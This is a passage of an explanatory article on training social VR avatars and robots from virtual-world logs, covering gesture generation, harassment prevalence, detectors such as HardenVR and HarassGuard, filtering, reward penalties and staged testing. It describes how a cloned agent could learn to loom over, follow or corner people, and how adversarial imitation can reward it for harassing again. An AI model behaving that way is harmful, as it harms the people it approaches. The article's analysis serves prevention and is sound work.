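For an upper arm of 30 cm, a forearm of 25 cm and a wrist 45 cm from the shoulder, the elbow angle is about 109 degrees. But the arm can swing around the line from shoulder to wrist without moving either end, so the elbow could be anywhere on a circle with a radius of about 16 cm. The rotation of the hand controller rules out part of the circle, because a forearm can only twist so far, and the software picks a natural-looking position on the rest. So someone who tucks their elbows in to make room for a neighbour may appear with their elbows out.

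The software has to invent the legs. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025), part of Meta's research on photorealistic avatars, describes a model that learned to do this from recordings of 128 people, who each moved for about 45 minutes inside a dome of cameras. The model takes upper-body and hand movements in windows of about 1.2 seconds and generates a full body to match. This is far easier than starting from three points, but the legs it generates are still only plausible.

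An agent trained on reconstructed bodies partly learns patterns introduced by the reconstruction software. A developer can avoid this by scoring the agent only on the head and hands, and leaving a robot's own balance software to control its legs.

### Turning speech into gesture

Programs that generate gestures take a recording of speech, sometimes with a transcript, and output the angle of every joint in each frame. Early ones learned to predict a single movement. A speaker who says "huge" might spread both hands or raise one. A program trained to minimise squared error produces a limp movement in between, much as the policy in the passing example walked straight at the stranger.

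Newer programs turn random noise into a gesture. The model that Meta trained on its own recordings uses a method called flow matching. In the usual form of training, software mixes a recorded gesture g with noise n:

x = (1 − t) × n + t × g

Here t runs from 0, which is all noise, to 1, which is all gesture. A neural network receives x, t and the speech, and learns to predict g − n, the direction from the noise to the gesture. To make a new gesture, the software starts with fresh noise and moves it a little at a time in the predicted direction. Different noise leads to different gestures, so the agent can spread both hands one time and raise one hand the next.

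Meta's models take the voices of both people in a conversation, so they can also generate a listener's nods and smiles. In live conversation, a program can't wait for the end of a sentence before it starts moving the avatar. *GestureFAR* (2026) distinguishes programs that run without the complete utterance from stricter ones that use no future sound at all. *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* (2026) connects a program of this kind to a speech model, so an avatar gestures as it answers the user.

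### What the programs learned from

None of these programs learned from the logs of a social VR platform. Many learned from BEAT2, which contains about 60 hours of motion capture from 25 speakers. Meta's learned from video. Agrawal and colleagues filmed 4,284 people talking face to face in pairs, for a total of 4,065 hours, and used software to estimate their poses. They recorded in person because earlier research had found that turn-taking, gaze and feelings of closeness are different on video and audio calls. They might also be different in headset conversations.

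About a third of those hours are improvised, mostly by professional actors, who played behaviour that is rare in a laboratory, such as bullying. Written prompts set the attitude each person was to take, such as arrogant or accommodating. A developer can therefore leave out the arrogant conversations, which would be much harder with an unlabelled public log. However, an actor's idea of arrogance may not match how arrogant people behave.

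Headset logs have a clear advantage over these videos because they record both people's positions in the same coordinates. Two cameras filmed each pair at the same time, but the recordings don't show where the two people were in relation to each other. When Agrawal and colleagues placed two of the resulting avatars face to face, the avatars didn't necessarily make eye contact. From a virtual world's logs, a program could learn to turn towards a partner or point at an object.

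Researchers have begun to use this advantage. The Human–Scene Interaction Workshop offers MM-Conv, a dataset of about 2,000 clips of people pointing during conversations in VR, with a description of the 3D scene. In the workshop's 2026 contest, programs receive speech, a scene and the position of a target, and must generate a pointing gesture at the right moment and in the right direction. MM-Conv is direct evidence that VR recordings can supply training data for gesture, although it is a research dataset, not a log from a public platform.

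### How convincing the gestures are

Published ratings of generated gestures were misleading for years. Raters tend to say that smooth, lifelike movement suits the speech, even when the program ignored the speech. In *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 papers from leading conferences and found that none corrected for this when testing how well gestures fit speech.

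The researchers designed two tests, building on GENEA, a series of open contests in gesture generation. Raters compared silent videos to judge realism. To judge how well gestures fit speech, raters watched the same movement twice, once with its own speech and once with another sentence from the same speaker, and chose the better match. A model whose gestures are unrelated to the speech would score 0.5 on this second test. More than 600 people cast 16,000 votes on six models and on human motion capture.

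The best of the six scored about 0.60 on fit to speech, and three were close to chance. Then Meta's model joined the comparison. The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026) gives results based on 20,000 votes:

| Source of the movement | Realism (Elo rating) | Fit to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion capture | 1118 | 0.739 |
| Seamless (Meta) | 1112 | 0.751 |
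| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 0.495 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 0.491 |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 0.600 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 0.573 |
| AMUSE | 818 | 0.518 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 0.609 |

Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two of them predicts how often one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A six-point gap means raters would prefer Meta's model to a real person's movement about 49% of the time. They would prefer DiffuseStyleGesture to a real person's movement about 8% of the time. Meta's model had never trained on the BEAT2 speakers, which makes its result more impressive.

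This is strong evidence that a program can learn gestures to accompany speech well enough to pass for human in a clip of 7 to 12 seconds, with the face masked and the frame cut at the knees. Even the human score was only 0.74, probably because a gesture that fits the rhythm of one sentence often suits another. The raters were all native English speakers, and nobody asked them whether a gesture was polite, so an agent could score equally well with gestures that are too large for a hospital ward.

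In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026), raters still scored human motion above that of three other models on all five qualities tested, though the models came closest on variety. The 2026 GENEA contest switched to Meta's recordings. In the call for entries, *GENEA Challenge @ ECCV 2026*, Yoon (2026) announced optional tests of whether a gesture suits a particular word and whether it suits what the other person is doing. An agent's manners depend much more on whether its gestures suit what the other person is doing than on realism.

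Raters can also favour the wrong behaviour. In Meta's own test, 105 people compared 20-second conversations, and two of its three models did about as well as real movement. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that flaws in how they rendered the real movement helped the models. They had also noticed that raters tend to prefer lively synthetic behaviour to real people who are barely moving. A developer who picks the highest-rated model could therefore end up with an agent that moves too much when it should be still, such as when someone is telling it bad news.

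Results from tests in VR headsets are less encouraging. *Evaluation of Generative Models for Emotional 3D Animation Generation in VR* (Chhatre, Guarese and colleagues, 2025) had 48 people sit 1.5 metres from a virtual character that answered a prompt with prepared speech and gestures. Three models generated the character's movement in turn, and a fourth version reconstructed a real performer from video. All four received a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale for natural body movement. Because the reconstruction of a real person scored no higher, the equal ratings don't show that the models move as naturally as people. The performer's facial expressions did seem more natural than those of one model, EMAGE.

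Participants identified the right level of emotional energy in 61% of the happy clips and 79% of the neutral ones, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They found happy animations more realistic than neutral ones, which is a drawback for an agent that will spend most of its time in calm conversation. Meta's newer model was not among the three.

### Waves and head tilts

Gestures with an agreed meaning are much rarer than the small beats that accompany speech, so a log holds fewer examples of them. A developer also can't tell from the shape of a wave that it means hello, and has to work that out from the context. If people raise a hand within a few seconds of someone's arrival, and the newcomer usually does the same, the movement is probably a greeting. Among VRChat's mutes, the same movement in the middle of a conversation may be an answer.

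Equipment also shapes these gestures. Users without hand tracking can't wave a hand, but they can greet people by tilting their heads from side to side, and others in the room can learn to tilt back. An agent trained to copy the behaviour logged in such a room would greet some people with a hand wave and others with a head tilt, in proportions that depend on what equipment the users happened to own.

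A robot with an arm has no reason to copy the tilt, which only makes up for missing hardware. People in a hospital corridor have never learned the custom and might think the robot was puzzled or broken. A robot with a movable head and no arms is in much the same position as the users who tilt, but it would still do better to say hello aloud.

Agents should learn to greet people rather than copy a particular movement. This requires the log to record each person's device. If the tilts come from people without tracked hands, at moments when others wave, a developer can label both movements as greetings and let each agent greet people in whatever way its body allows.

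Some hand movements in a log have no meaning. Legally Sociable quotes the moderator's observation that people who fidget with their controllers make their virtual hands bounce around, which distracts others. The person fidgeting may not notice. A cloned character would learn to bounce its hands, and a robot that did so could hit someone.

### Why a pat on the head doesn't transfer

In the same article, a person named Myer suggests that newcomers have a habit of patting strangers on the head because many of them come from gaming and don't fully grasp that there is a person behind every avatar. A robot shouldn't copy this habit, even if everyone in a community enjoys it.

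In a virtual world viewed through an ordinary headset, a user who pats another user's avatar feels no resistance, and the recipient feels no contact. The pat may still be unwelcome, and people's bodies react when an avatar comes too close, but it can't hurt the recipient's neck or disturb a bandage. The recipient can also block the other user or take off the headset. A patient in bed has neither option with a robot and may not be able to move away.

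A log also contains no measurement of force. Virtual hands often sink into the avatars they touch, because nothing stops them. Suppose a recorded pat ends 5 cm below the surface of the other avatar's head, and a robot copies the path exactly. Engineers often program a robot arm to act like a spring that pulls the hand towards its target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm would press with a force of:

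1,000 × 0.05 = 50 newtons

That is about the weight of a 5 kg bag of rice on somebody's head. Walking through another user, which the moderator also considers mildly rude, would become a collision.

The log may also understate how much people like a gesture. Records made under Meta's original 1.2-metre boundary, for example, would contain few pats, however much people liked them.

An animated character could reasonably join in a patting custom once the community has confirmed the custom, starting with people who have patted the character first. For a robot, it is safer to start by deleting every recorded action in which a hand reaches another person's body, and then add back only the touches its job requires, such as shaking hands or helping someone stand up. The robot should learn those touches from physical demonstrations, with the person's permission each time. Deliberately abusive touch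 needs separate treatment, because it can look much like a friendly pat in the data.

### Copying the person in front of you

An agent could also copy the gestures of the person it is talking to. People tend to mirror one another's posture and expressions, and psychologists associate this with rapport. In an early experiment by Bailenson and Yee, people wearing headsets found a virtual character more persuasive and rated it more positively when it subtly copied their head movements.

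Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, tested whether this still works when the character can hold a conversation. Twenty people each talked four times with a virtual counsellor, which asked moderately personal questions. In two of the conversations, it copied their smiles, lowered brows, slouching and head tilts after two to four seconds. A head tilt had to exceed 10 degrees to be copied, and the counsellor tilted its own head by at most 30 degrees. The counsellor's wording also varied. In half of the conversations it acknowledged people's feelings and picked up details they had mentioned, and in the other half it stayed neutral.

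The warmer wording raised the average empathy score from 44.4 to 51.3, a statistically significant difference. The score also rose with mirroring, from 46.5 to 49.2, but that difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.27). Ratings of how human the counsellor seemed rose from 7.3 to 8.6 with mirroring, just short of significance (p = 0.052). Mirroring had no detectable effect on how eerie the counsellor seemed.

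With 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Some participants hardly smiled or slouched, so the counsellor had little to copy. The counsellor also cut several people off mid-sentence, which may have mattered more to them than its posture. Still, the results suggest that a developer with limited time should work on what the agent says and when before teaching it to mirror.

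Among the eight women, those whom the counsellor mirrored for longer rated it higher for empathy and humanness. Gomez and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The counsellor could only return smiles, and people smile more at someone they like, so a simpler explanation than mirroring is that the women who liked the counsellor smiled at it more and also rated it higher.

A program can learn mirroring from recordings instead of following fixed rules like the counsellor's. Some of Meta's models receive the partner's visible behaviour as well as both voices, so they can return a smile. Raters liked those versions least in Meta's early tests, so reacting to another person's body seems harder to learn than moving in time with one's own speech.

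Logs from virtual worlds could help here because they record both people's movements together. A developer could count how often one person's head tilt follows another's within four seconds, then repeat the count with partners shuffled at random. A higher count among the real pairs would be evidence of mirroring. The agent would still need to know which acts to return, since it should copy a head tilt meant as a wave but not a stranger's pat on the head.

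## Preventing the agent from learning harassment

Some of the touching and crowding in a public log is abuse. An agent that learns from such a log how people approach one another could also learn embodied harassment, which means using an avatar to loom over, grope, follow or block someone. A developer who wants to keep harassment out of the training data needs to know roughly how common it is. Published surveys show that many users have experienced harassment, but not what share of recorded interactions is abusive.

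### How many people have experienced it

In 2018 the researcher Jessica Outlaw surveyed more than 600 people who regularly used VR headsets. Schultz (2018), in *Jessica Outlaw's Survey on Virtual Harassment*, reports that 49% of the women had been sexually harassed at least once. The figure for men was 36%, according to Voices of VR, a podcast on which Outlaw discussed the results. About 27% of the respondents were women, so the 49% is roughly 80 out of 160 women. Outlaw said that many respondents were industry insiders recruited through social media, and they may have spent more time in VR than ordinary headset owners.

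Virtual Girl Nem and Liudmila Bredikhina, who also ran the surveys of VRChat's users, published a survey on harassment in 2022. It drew 876 responses, according to grape Japan. Davidson reports that 57.8% of respondents had experienced harassment while using VRChat, and 69% had seen someone else experience it. The invitation, which Otaku USA quoted, stated the survey's topic, so people who had experienced harassment had more reason to answer. *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment* (2025) cites research in which a smaller share of social VR players, 42%, had witnessed harassment at least once.

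In the largest survey, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 5,005 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about 12 kinds of harm. The sample was nationally representative, according to the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Metaverse risks and harms among US youth*. Galoustian's *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth Revealed* (2024) reports that more than 44% had received hate speech or slurs, 35% had faced harassment and almost 19% had experienced sexual harassment. Galoustian doesn't say whether these are shares of all the teenagers or only of those who use VR, but Science News Explores' *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games* describes most of them as shares of VR users. That is more plausible, because 44% of the whole sample would be about 2,200 teenagers, and only about 1,630 owned a headset.

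According to *The metaverse* (2023), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, 71% of 259 adults who had met others in the metaverse through headsets or touch devices reported at least one negative experience there in the past year. These experiences included hacked accounts, and the most common was being left out by other people, so 71% is not a harassment rate. However, 9% said that someone had touched them in a way they didn't like through a haptic device, which lets the wearer feel contact.

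The often-repeated figure of one abusive incident every seven minutes in VRChat comes from 11 hours and 30 minutes of recordings from late 2021. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *New research shows Metaverse is not safe for kids* reports that its researchers found 100 potential violations of Facebook's VR policies in these recordings, including racist slurs and graphic sexual content as well as harassment. The count would probably have been different in other rooms.

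### Why these figures don't give a rate

A survey that asks whether something has ever happened to someone counts people, but an agent learns from interactions. Suppose every encounter carries the same chance p of harassment. After n encounters, the share of people who have experienced it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Outlaw's result of 49% for female respondents is consistent with rates of sexual harassment per encounter that differ a hundredfold. It would mean that 3.3% of encounters involved sexual harassment if each respondent had had 20 encounters, but only 0.03% if each had had 2,000.

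The VRChat count doesn't include how long each incident lasted. If the 100 incidents took 10 seconds each, abuse filled 2.4% of the recordings, and if they took a minute each, it filled 14.5%. Most people in the room may also have been behaving well during each incident.

Gerritse, Folpmers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing research in *Classifying Harms in Social VR* and found no consensus on which behaviour is harmful. Ordinary users disagree too. When Outlaw's survey came out, Voices of VR quoted one comment that read "Oh grow up. It’s pixels on a screen." If a developer hired people with that view to label recordings, the labels would show hardly any harassment.

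Developers therefore have to measure the rate of abuse in their own logs. They could draw 2,000 short clips at random and have several people label each one, including some people from the groups that harassers most often target. If 40 of the clips were abusive, the rate in the whole log would probably be between 1.4% and 2.6%.

### How an agent could learn to harass

The simplest way for an agent to learn harassment is by copying it. If 2% of the approaches in a log are abusive and a cloned agent that approaches 200 people a day reproduces them at the same rate, it will harass about four people a day. Inverse reinforcement learning could produce worse behaviour if the developer fits separate preferences for different groups of users and one of those groups consists of harassers. An agent that plans from that group's preferences could find ways to corner people that nobody in the log tried.

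An agent could also learn whom to harass. Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues (2019), in *Harassment in Social Virtual Reality*, interviewed 25 users and found that the few clues to identity in VR, such as a voice that suggests gender or dialect, made some people more likely to be harassed. Only two of the 25 were women, although the researchers had tried to recruit more, according to a companion paper, *Harassment in Social VR*. In Nem and Bredikhina's survey, men were more likely to be harassed if they used a female avatar.

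Targeted harassment can be hard to spot in summary statistics. Suppose people usually stop 1.2 metres from whoever they approach, but come within 30 centimetres of a feminine avatar 5% of the time and of a masculine avatar 1% of the time. The average distances are almost the same, at about 1.16 and 1.19 metres. A cloned agent that can see the avatars would come that close to the feminine ones five times as often. Removing avatar appearance from its inputs would help, but the agent might learn the same pattern from voices. To check, a developer could run the agent through one scene several times, changing only the avatar or the voice, and see whether it stands closer to some people than to others.

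Finally, an agent could take a victim's silence for acceptance. Logs already miss many objections, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *HardenVR* (2024) that a harasser can also teleport away before the target has time to respond. The log then shows a hand touching someone and no reaction, just as it would if the person didn't mind.

Even when targets respond, an agent may misunderstand them. Fiani and Marsella (2022) mention a user who held up a palm, as in "talk to the hand", to fend off unwanted contact. An agent that had learned to treat raised hands as greetings might wave back and come closer. Fiani and Marsella also note that a harasser can blame a tracking error, and the log may not show whether that is true.

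### What detectors can find

HardenVR looks for harassment in motion data. To train it, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 22 people, in groups of two to four, act out a list of behaviours on a customised version of Mozilla Hubs, a social VR platform. Eight of the behaviours counted as harassment, including punching, pinching, grabbing and pointing at others, and four were friendly or neutral, such as hugging and shaking hands. The recordings contain more than 20,000 behaviours, with about one act of harassment for every five ordinary ones.

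For each moment, HardenVR receives 42 numbers about a person: six for the avatar's position and rotation, 20 for the hands and 16 for the controls on the two hand controllers. It groups avatars that are near each other to ignore people who aren't involved. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, then relates their movements and classifies what happened. HardenVR was right 98.26% of the time, compared with 83.04% for the best of the existing activity-recognition programs that the researchers trained on the same data.

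Much of that success depends on the controller inputs. The researchers specified which controls people should use for each behaviour. A punch, for example, used both buttons, the thumbstick, the trigger and the grip, while a push used only one control. The inputs therefore came close to labelling some behaviours. Accuracy fell when the researchers left them out. The drop appears on a chart without an exact figure, but every version with controller inputs did better than every version without them.

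HardenVR's 98% accuracy shouldn't be expected on the Stanford recordings from ENGAGE, which contain head and hand positions but no button presses. Its test participants were also told which buttons to hold, unlike real harassers. The test left out looming, following and blocking, the kinds of harassment that an agent learning where to stand would be most likely to copy. HardenVR also can't detect intentions. If someone reaches for a handshake and accidentally touches the other person's face, it reports a slap.

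*HarassGuard* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harassment could be detected from video. Fourteen people, all using the same humanoid avatar, took turns playing harasser and target in small groups. They acted out looming, following, blocking, punching, slapping and hitting with objects, and also recorded harmless play and conversation. Afterwards they rated looming, the kind of harassment that looks most like ordinary closeness, as the most realistic, at 4.24 on average, and blows as the least, at 2.88.

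HarassGuard takes six still frames from each 10-second clip and passes them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Written instructions define harassment and list things to check, such as whether anyone is following or cornering another person. After further training on 200 clips, the system correctly judged whether a clip was abusive 88.09% of the time. A conventional video classifier scored 88.04% but needed 1,115 training clips. The best version of HarassGuard correctly identified the type of behaviour 68.85% of the time, slightly below the conventional classifier's 70.57%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

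The 88% is less impressive than it seems, because 76% of the clips were abusive and a program that always answered "abusive" would have been right 76% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report that the system's average success rate across the two classes was 82.6%. If a is the share of abusive clips it got right and b the share of harmless ones:

0.76a + 0.24b = 0.881

(a + b) / 2 = 0.826

These equations give a = 0.93 and b = 0.72, so the system caught 93% of the abusive clips but wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless ones.

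The room may also have helped the models classify some clips. *HarassGuard Dataset*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, lists 520 clips from the conversation room, of which only 30 are harmless, and 105 from a climbing room, all harmless. A detector trained on such clips could score well by labelling every conversation clip harmful and every climbing clip harmless. The tests also left out clips with more than two people, because the models confused the avatars. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the models would perform on group conversations, which would make up much of a sociable agent's training data.

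Lee and colleagues used video partly because motion data can identify people. Using video adds no privacy if a developer already has a motion log, but the developer could still use a video detector by replaying the log and filming the replay from any angle.

### Filtering 100,000 clips

Neither team used its detector to clean an agent's training data, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a log contains 100,000 clips, of which 2,000 (2%) are abusive, and a filter classifies 88% of both abusive and harmless clips correctly. The filter removes 1,760 abusive clips and 11,760 harmless ones. Of the 86,480 clips that remain, 240 (0.28%) are abusive.

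| Filter | Abusive clips left | Harmless clips left | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Right on 88% of both kinds | 240 | 86,240 | 0.28% |
| Right on 93% of abusive and 72% of harmless clips | 140 | 70,560 | 0.20% |

The 88% filter cuts abuse by a factor of seven, but a cloned agent that meets 200 people a day would still harass someone about every other day. The last row uses the success rates that HarassGuard's scores imply. A filter with those rates leaves fewer abusive clips, but it throws away more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

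Both detectors rely partly on closeness and contact, so they will tend to wrongly remove friendly closeness, such as hugs or two friends leaning over the same object. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless clips show friends standing close together, and the 88% filter wrongly removes 70% of them. Its overall error rate could still be 12%, because it would make mistakes less often on the other 93,000. But friendly closeness would fall from 5% of the log to 1.7%, leaving the agent few examples of when people welcome someone coming near. The filter would also remove more behaviour from communities that like to stand close.

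Human reviewers could recover many of these clips. Utrecht University's *Moderating Social XR* describes a project that plans to have moderators check whatever its AI models flag as potential harassment. A developer could do the same before training. In the example, the 88% filter flags 13,520 clips. Watching them all at 10 seconds each would take about 38 hours, which is little time for recovering up to 11,760 harmless clips. To find the 240 abusive clips that the filter missed, reviewers would have to watch all the unflagged clips, which would take another 240 hours. They would also need to know whether the people in a clip are friends, since a hug and an unwanted grab can look alike.

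### Learning from bad examples

A developer can also keep the abusive clips and train the agent to avoid what they show. For example, training can reward the policy for giving abusive actions a low probability and harmless ones a high probability. Whether this works better than deleting the clips depends on what the agent can observe.

Suppose that out of 100 recorded approaches, 92 end at a normal distance, five are friends leaning in close, and three are harassers doing the same to strangers. An agent trained by plain behaviour cloning leans in 8% of the time. If a perfect filter removes the three abusive approaches, the agent leans in 5.2% of the time. If the developer instead keeps them as negative examples with the same weight as the rest, the rate is 5%, almost no improvement over filtering. Giving them ten times the weight lowers the rate to 3.9%, but the agent then leans in less with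 friends too.

In each case the agent can't tell friends from strangers, so it leans in at random. If it could check whether two people are on each other's friend lists, and ten of the 100 approaches were between friends, training with the negative examples would teach it to lean in half the time with friends and never with strangers. Giving the agent information about the relationship helps much more than changing the training formula.

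Negative examples also need reliable labels, because mislabelling a harmless clip as harassment teaches the agent to avoid harmless behaviour. The same mistake during filtering only removes one training example. Developers could start with the acted recordings from these two studies, but the HarassGuard clips are available only for non-commercial research, so a company couldn't use them to build a product.

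### Penalties in the reward

If the agent learns partly by trial and error, the developer can subtract points for harassment. The discomfort formula that Kou and colleagues used is a penalty of this kind. It worked well for walking past people, but it would do little to prevent following, because it scores each moment separately and penalises walking a metre behind someone less than standing a metre in front of them. An agent could follow a person all evening and lose few points. To discourage this, the penalty would have to grow with the time the agent had spent near the same person uninvited.

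Penalties can also conflict with adversarial imitation, in which a classifier rewards the agent for behaviour that seems human. Suppose 3% of recorded approaches are looming, and a share q of the agent's approaches are. With the best possible classifier, the agent's reward for looming is:

ln(1 + 0.03/q)

When the agent looms as often as people do, the reward for looming is 0.69, the same as for an ordinary approach. If it looms only 0.3% of the time, the reward rises to 2.40, because the classifier has learned that looming is a strong sign of a human. This training therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to resume harassing people as its harassment becomes rarer.

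If the developer subtracts one point each time the agent looms, it ends up looming in about 0.7% of its approaches. Subtracting three points reduces this to 0.08%, but no fixed penalty brings it to zero. It is better to remove known abuse from the classifier's human examples as well, so that the classifier no longer treats looming as human behaviour.

### Learning from how targets react

A developer can use people's reactions to teach an agent what to avoid, rather than deciding in advance what counts as harassment. People sanction others by stepping back, muting or blocking, and an agent could learn to avoid whatever tends to provoke these reactions. This would help it treat friends and strangers differently, because friends rarely step back from a hug. It would also suit communities whose members stand unusually close to each other.

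An agent that learns from people's reactions learns nothing from people who don't react, and it may learn the wrong thing if it earns a reward whenever nobody objects. For example, a person with their back to a wall can't step back, so an agent that looked only for retreat would detect no objection and could learn to approach people in corners. A developer can reduce this risk by counting a lack of reaction as evidence only when the person had room to move away and time to respond.

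The public log also misses later reactions from some of the people most likely to object. Davidson reports that, in response to harassment, 43% of respondents in Nem and Bredikhina's survey decided they would be happier using VR less often, and 18% began using private worlds more. Asking people directly would fill some of the gap. DeepMind's playroom agents improved greatly when raters marked good and bad moments, although nobody asked those raters about harassment. In a virtual world, the best people to ask would be those the agent had just approached, and they should be able to answer privately after it leaves.

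### Fixed limits on the running agent

The remaining option is to restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has learned. A separate program checks each movement before the agent makes it and blocks any that would break a rule. This check doesn't depend on the training data, so it works even if the filter missed some abuse.

Meta's 1.2-metre personal boundary is a limit of this kind for human users. According to Scienceline, Meta announced it after a tester of Horizon Worlds reported that another user had groped her avatar. The boundary prevents most groping and looming. An agent's limit should be built into its own software, not left as a setting for each user to find. Galoustian reports that girls in the teenage survey used features such as personal boundaries more than boys did, but that teenagers as a whole used safety features infrequently.

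The limit should also restrict only the agent, not the people around it. If a barrier with a 1.2-metre radius kept everyone else away from the agent, an agent standing in the middle of a two-metre corridor would block it completely, which is another kind of harassment. People should be able to walk up to the agent, walk past it, or invite it closer.

An agent with a distance limit can still harass people. If its policy has learned to crowd people, it will approach as close as the limit allows and stay there, following anyone who steps back. It can also trail someone at 1.5 metres or block a doorway. Suppose 200 of the 240 abusive clips that the filter missed involve coming closer than 1.2 metres. The limit would prevent the agent from copying those, leaving 40 that mostly show following and blocking. Those 40 are about 0.05% of the filtered log, which would amount to one incident every 11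 days for an agent that meets 200 people a day.

More rules could cover some of these cases. The agent could move aside whenever it is between a person and the only exit, and stop following a stranger after 20 seconds. A guide robot, or a character that someone has asked to come along, would need an exception that ends as soon as the person tells it to stop.

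## Testing the agent and moving it into a robot

Filters, penalties and distance limits make harassment less likely, but a developer has to test the agent to find out how it behaves. The safest order is recordings of groups the agent has never seen, then simulated people, then volunteers in headsets, and finally a robot with somebody standing by to stop it. The developer should halt the work if any stage gives a bad result. Before testing starts, the developer has to decide what to measure.

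### Likeness, comfort and compliance

Likeness is how closely the agent's behaviour matches people's. Comfort is how at ease people feel near it. Compliance is how often it follows a stated norm. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose two people are talking in the middle of a room, and 20% of the people logged crossing the room walk between them. When asked, nearly everyone in the community tells the developer that people should go round. An agent that walks between the pair 20% of the time matches the log but breaks the norm on those crossings. If the agent always goes round, it follows the norm but no longer matches the log. It could still pass so close behind one of the pair that she flinches, which would make her uncomfortable without breaking the stated norm.

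Robotics researchers mostly care about comfort and compliance. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (making its goals easy to guess), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting the context. Human likeness isn't one of them, although natural movement counts towards comfort. A robot is more legible than most pedestrians if it calls out "corner" before a blind turn, as restaurant staff do.

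### The best company in the bar

An experiment in Second Life shows how behaving like a human can differ from behaving politely. In *Evaluating Realism for Virtual Supporting Characters*, Skorupski, McCoy and colleagues sent 24 participants, one at a time, into a virtual bar with eight other avatars. Participants had tasks such as finding the shyest patron and getting someone to buy them a drink. Nobody could speak or type, and the scenario gave loud dance music as the reason.

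People controlled three of the avatars. Simple scripts controlled two, cycling through lists of actions with some random variation. A more elaborate AI program controlled the other three and reacted to what the avatars around them did. The researchers wrote the program's behaviour by hand after watching people play similar roles, so the experiment didn't involve machine learning. They included delayed responses and imprecise turns to imitate the clumsiness of someone at a keyboard.

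| Controlled by | Roles | Sense of being with a person (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two regulars, one "spring breaker" | 3.88 |
| AI program | One regular, one "spring breaker", one waiter | 4.18 |
| Simple script | One wallflower, one generic patron | 3.64 |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance. The AI avatars came closer to the human-controlled avatars than to the scripted ones in how directly participants faced them and how often participants gestured at them, and those results were statistically significant. But the comparison with the scripted avatars isn't fair, because one of them was playing a wallflower, whose role is to keep away from people.

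On the questionnaire, the AI spring breaker, a party-goer who dances with strangers, scored as the most humanlike character in the bar, giving participants a significantly stronger sense of being with a person. It was also almost always closer to them than any human-controlled or scripted avatar, because it kept trying to dance with everyone. Skorupski and colleagues wrote that they would make it keep the same distances as the human spring breaker.

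Participants weren't asked whether they minded the spring breaker's behaviour. They gestured at the spring breaker more than at any other avatar, so some may have enjoyed the attention. The same behaviour would be much less welcome in a hospital, but a developer who chose between agents using only this questionnaire would have picked the spring breaker.

### Predicting groups it has never met

The easiest test to run uses recordings of whole groups that the developer kept out of the training data. At each moment the agent predicts what one member of the group will do next, and the developer compares this with what the person did. The prediction should reach about two seconds ahead, because a program that always predicted "no movement" would seem very accurate over a thirtieth of a second. The developer should also calculate a separate score for the moments when someone approaches, steps back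 or makes room.

This test measures how closely the agent behaves like people it hasn't met. The developer should look at each group's result as well as the average. If the agent's distances are wrong by 10 centimetres in nine groups and by 60 centimetres in the tenth, the average error is only 15 centimetres.

The work should stop if the agent fails to beat the "no movement" prediction in even one group, or if it chooses to come within 45 centimetres of people, the edge of Hall's intimate zone, more often than the recorded people did. A good score justifies only continuing the work, because accuracy on recorded actions was a poor guide to how well DeepMind's playroom agents did with live partners.

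### Simulated encounters

Francis and colleagues distinguish simulated pedestrians that replay recorded movements from those programmed to respond to the robot. Only tests with responsive pedestrians can reveal that an agent follows anyone who backs away from it. The developer can also write difficult cases, such as a person who retreats into a corner, freezes, or dodges to the same side as the agent.

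The developer should also add errors to the positions the agent receives. A log contains exact coordinates, but a robot has to use its sensors to estimate where people are, and one person may block its view of another.

Simulation makes it practical to look for rare failures. If an agent gets through n encounters without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 encounters without one, the rate could still be close to 1%, which is two serious failures a day for an agent that meets 200 people a day. To show with the same confidence that this agent fails less than once in ten days, the developer needs about 6,000 encounters without a serious failure.

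That calculation covers only encounters like the simulated ones, and Francis and colleagues describe simulated human behaviour as far more constrained than real behaviour. Simulated people also have no feelings to report, so the developer can count broken norms and close approaches but can't measure comfort. The developer should stop the work if the agent breaches a fixed limit even once, or if in any run it keeps following someone who is retreating.

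### Testing whether a model notices norms

Some embodied agents use a large AI model to plan what to do, such as whether to join a group or wait, and other software to control their movements. Researchers have built several tests of whether such models understand norms in physical settings.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first and let the partner use you as an anchor. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9%, compared with 92.4% for people. On 200 of the questions, which five people had checked, the best score was 64.7%.

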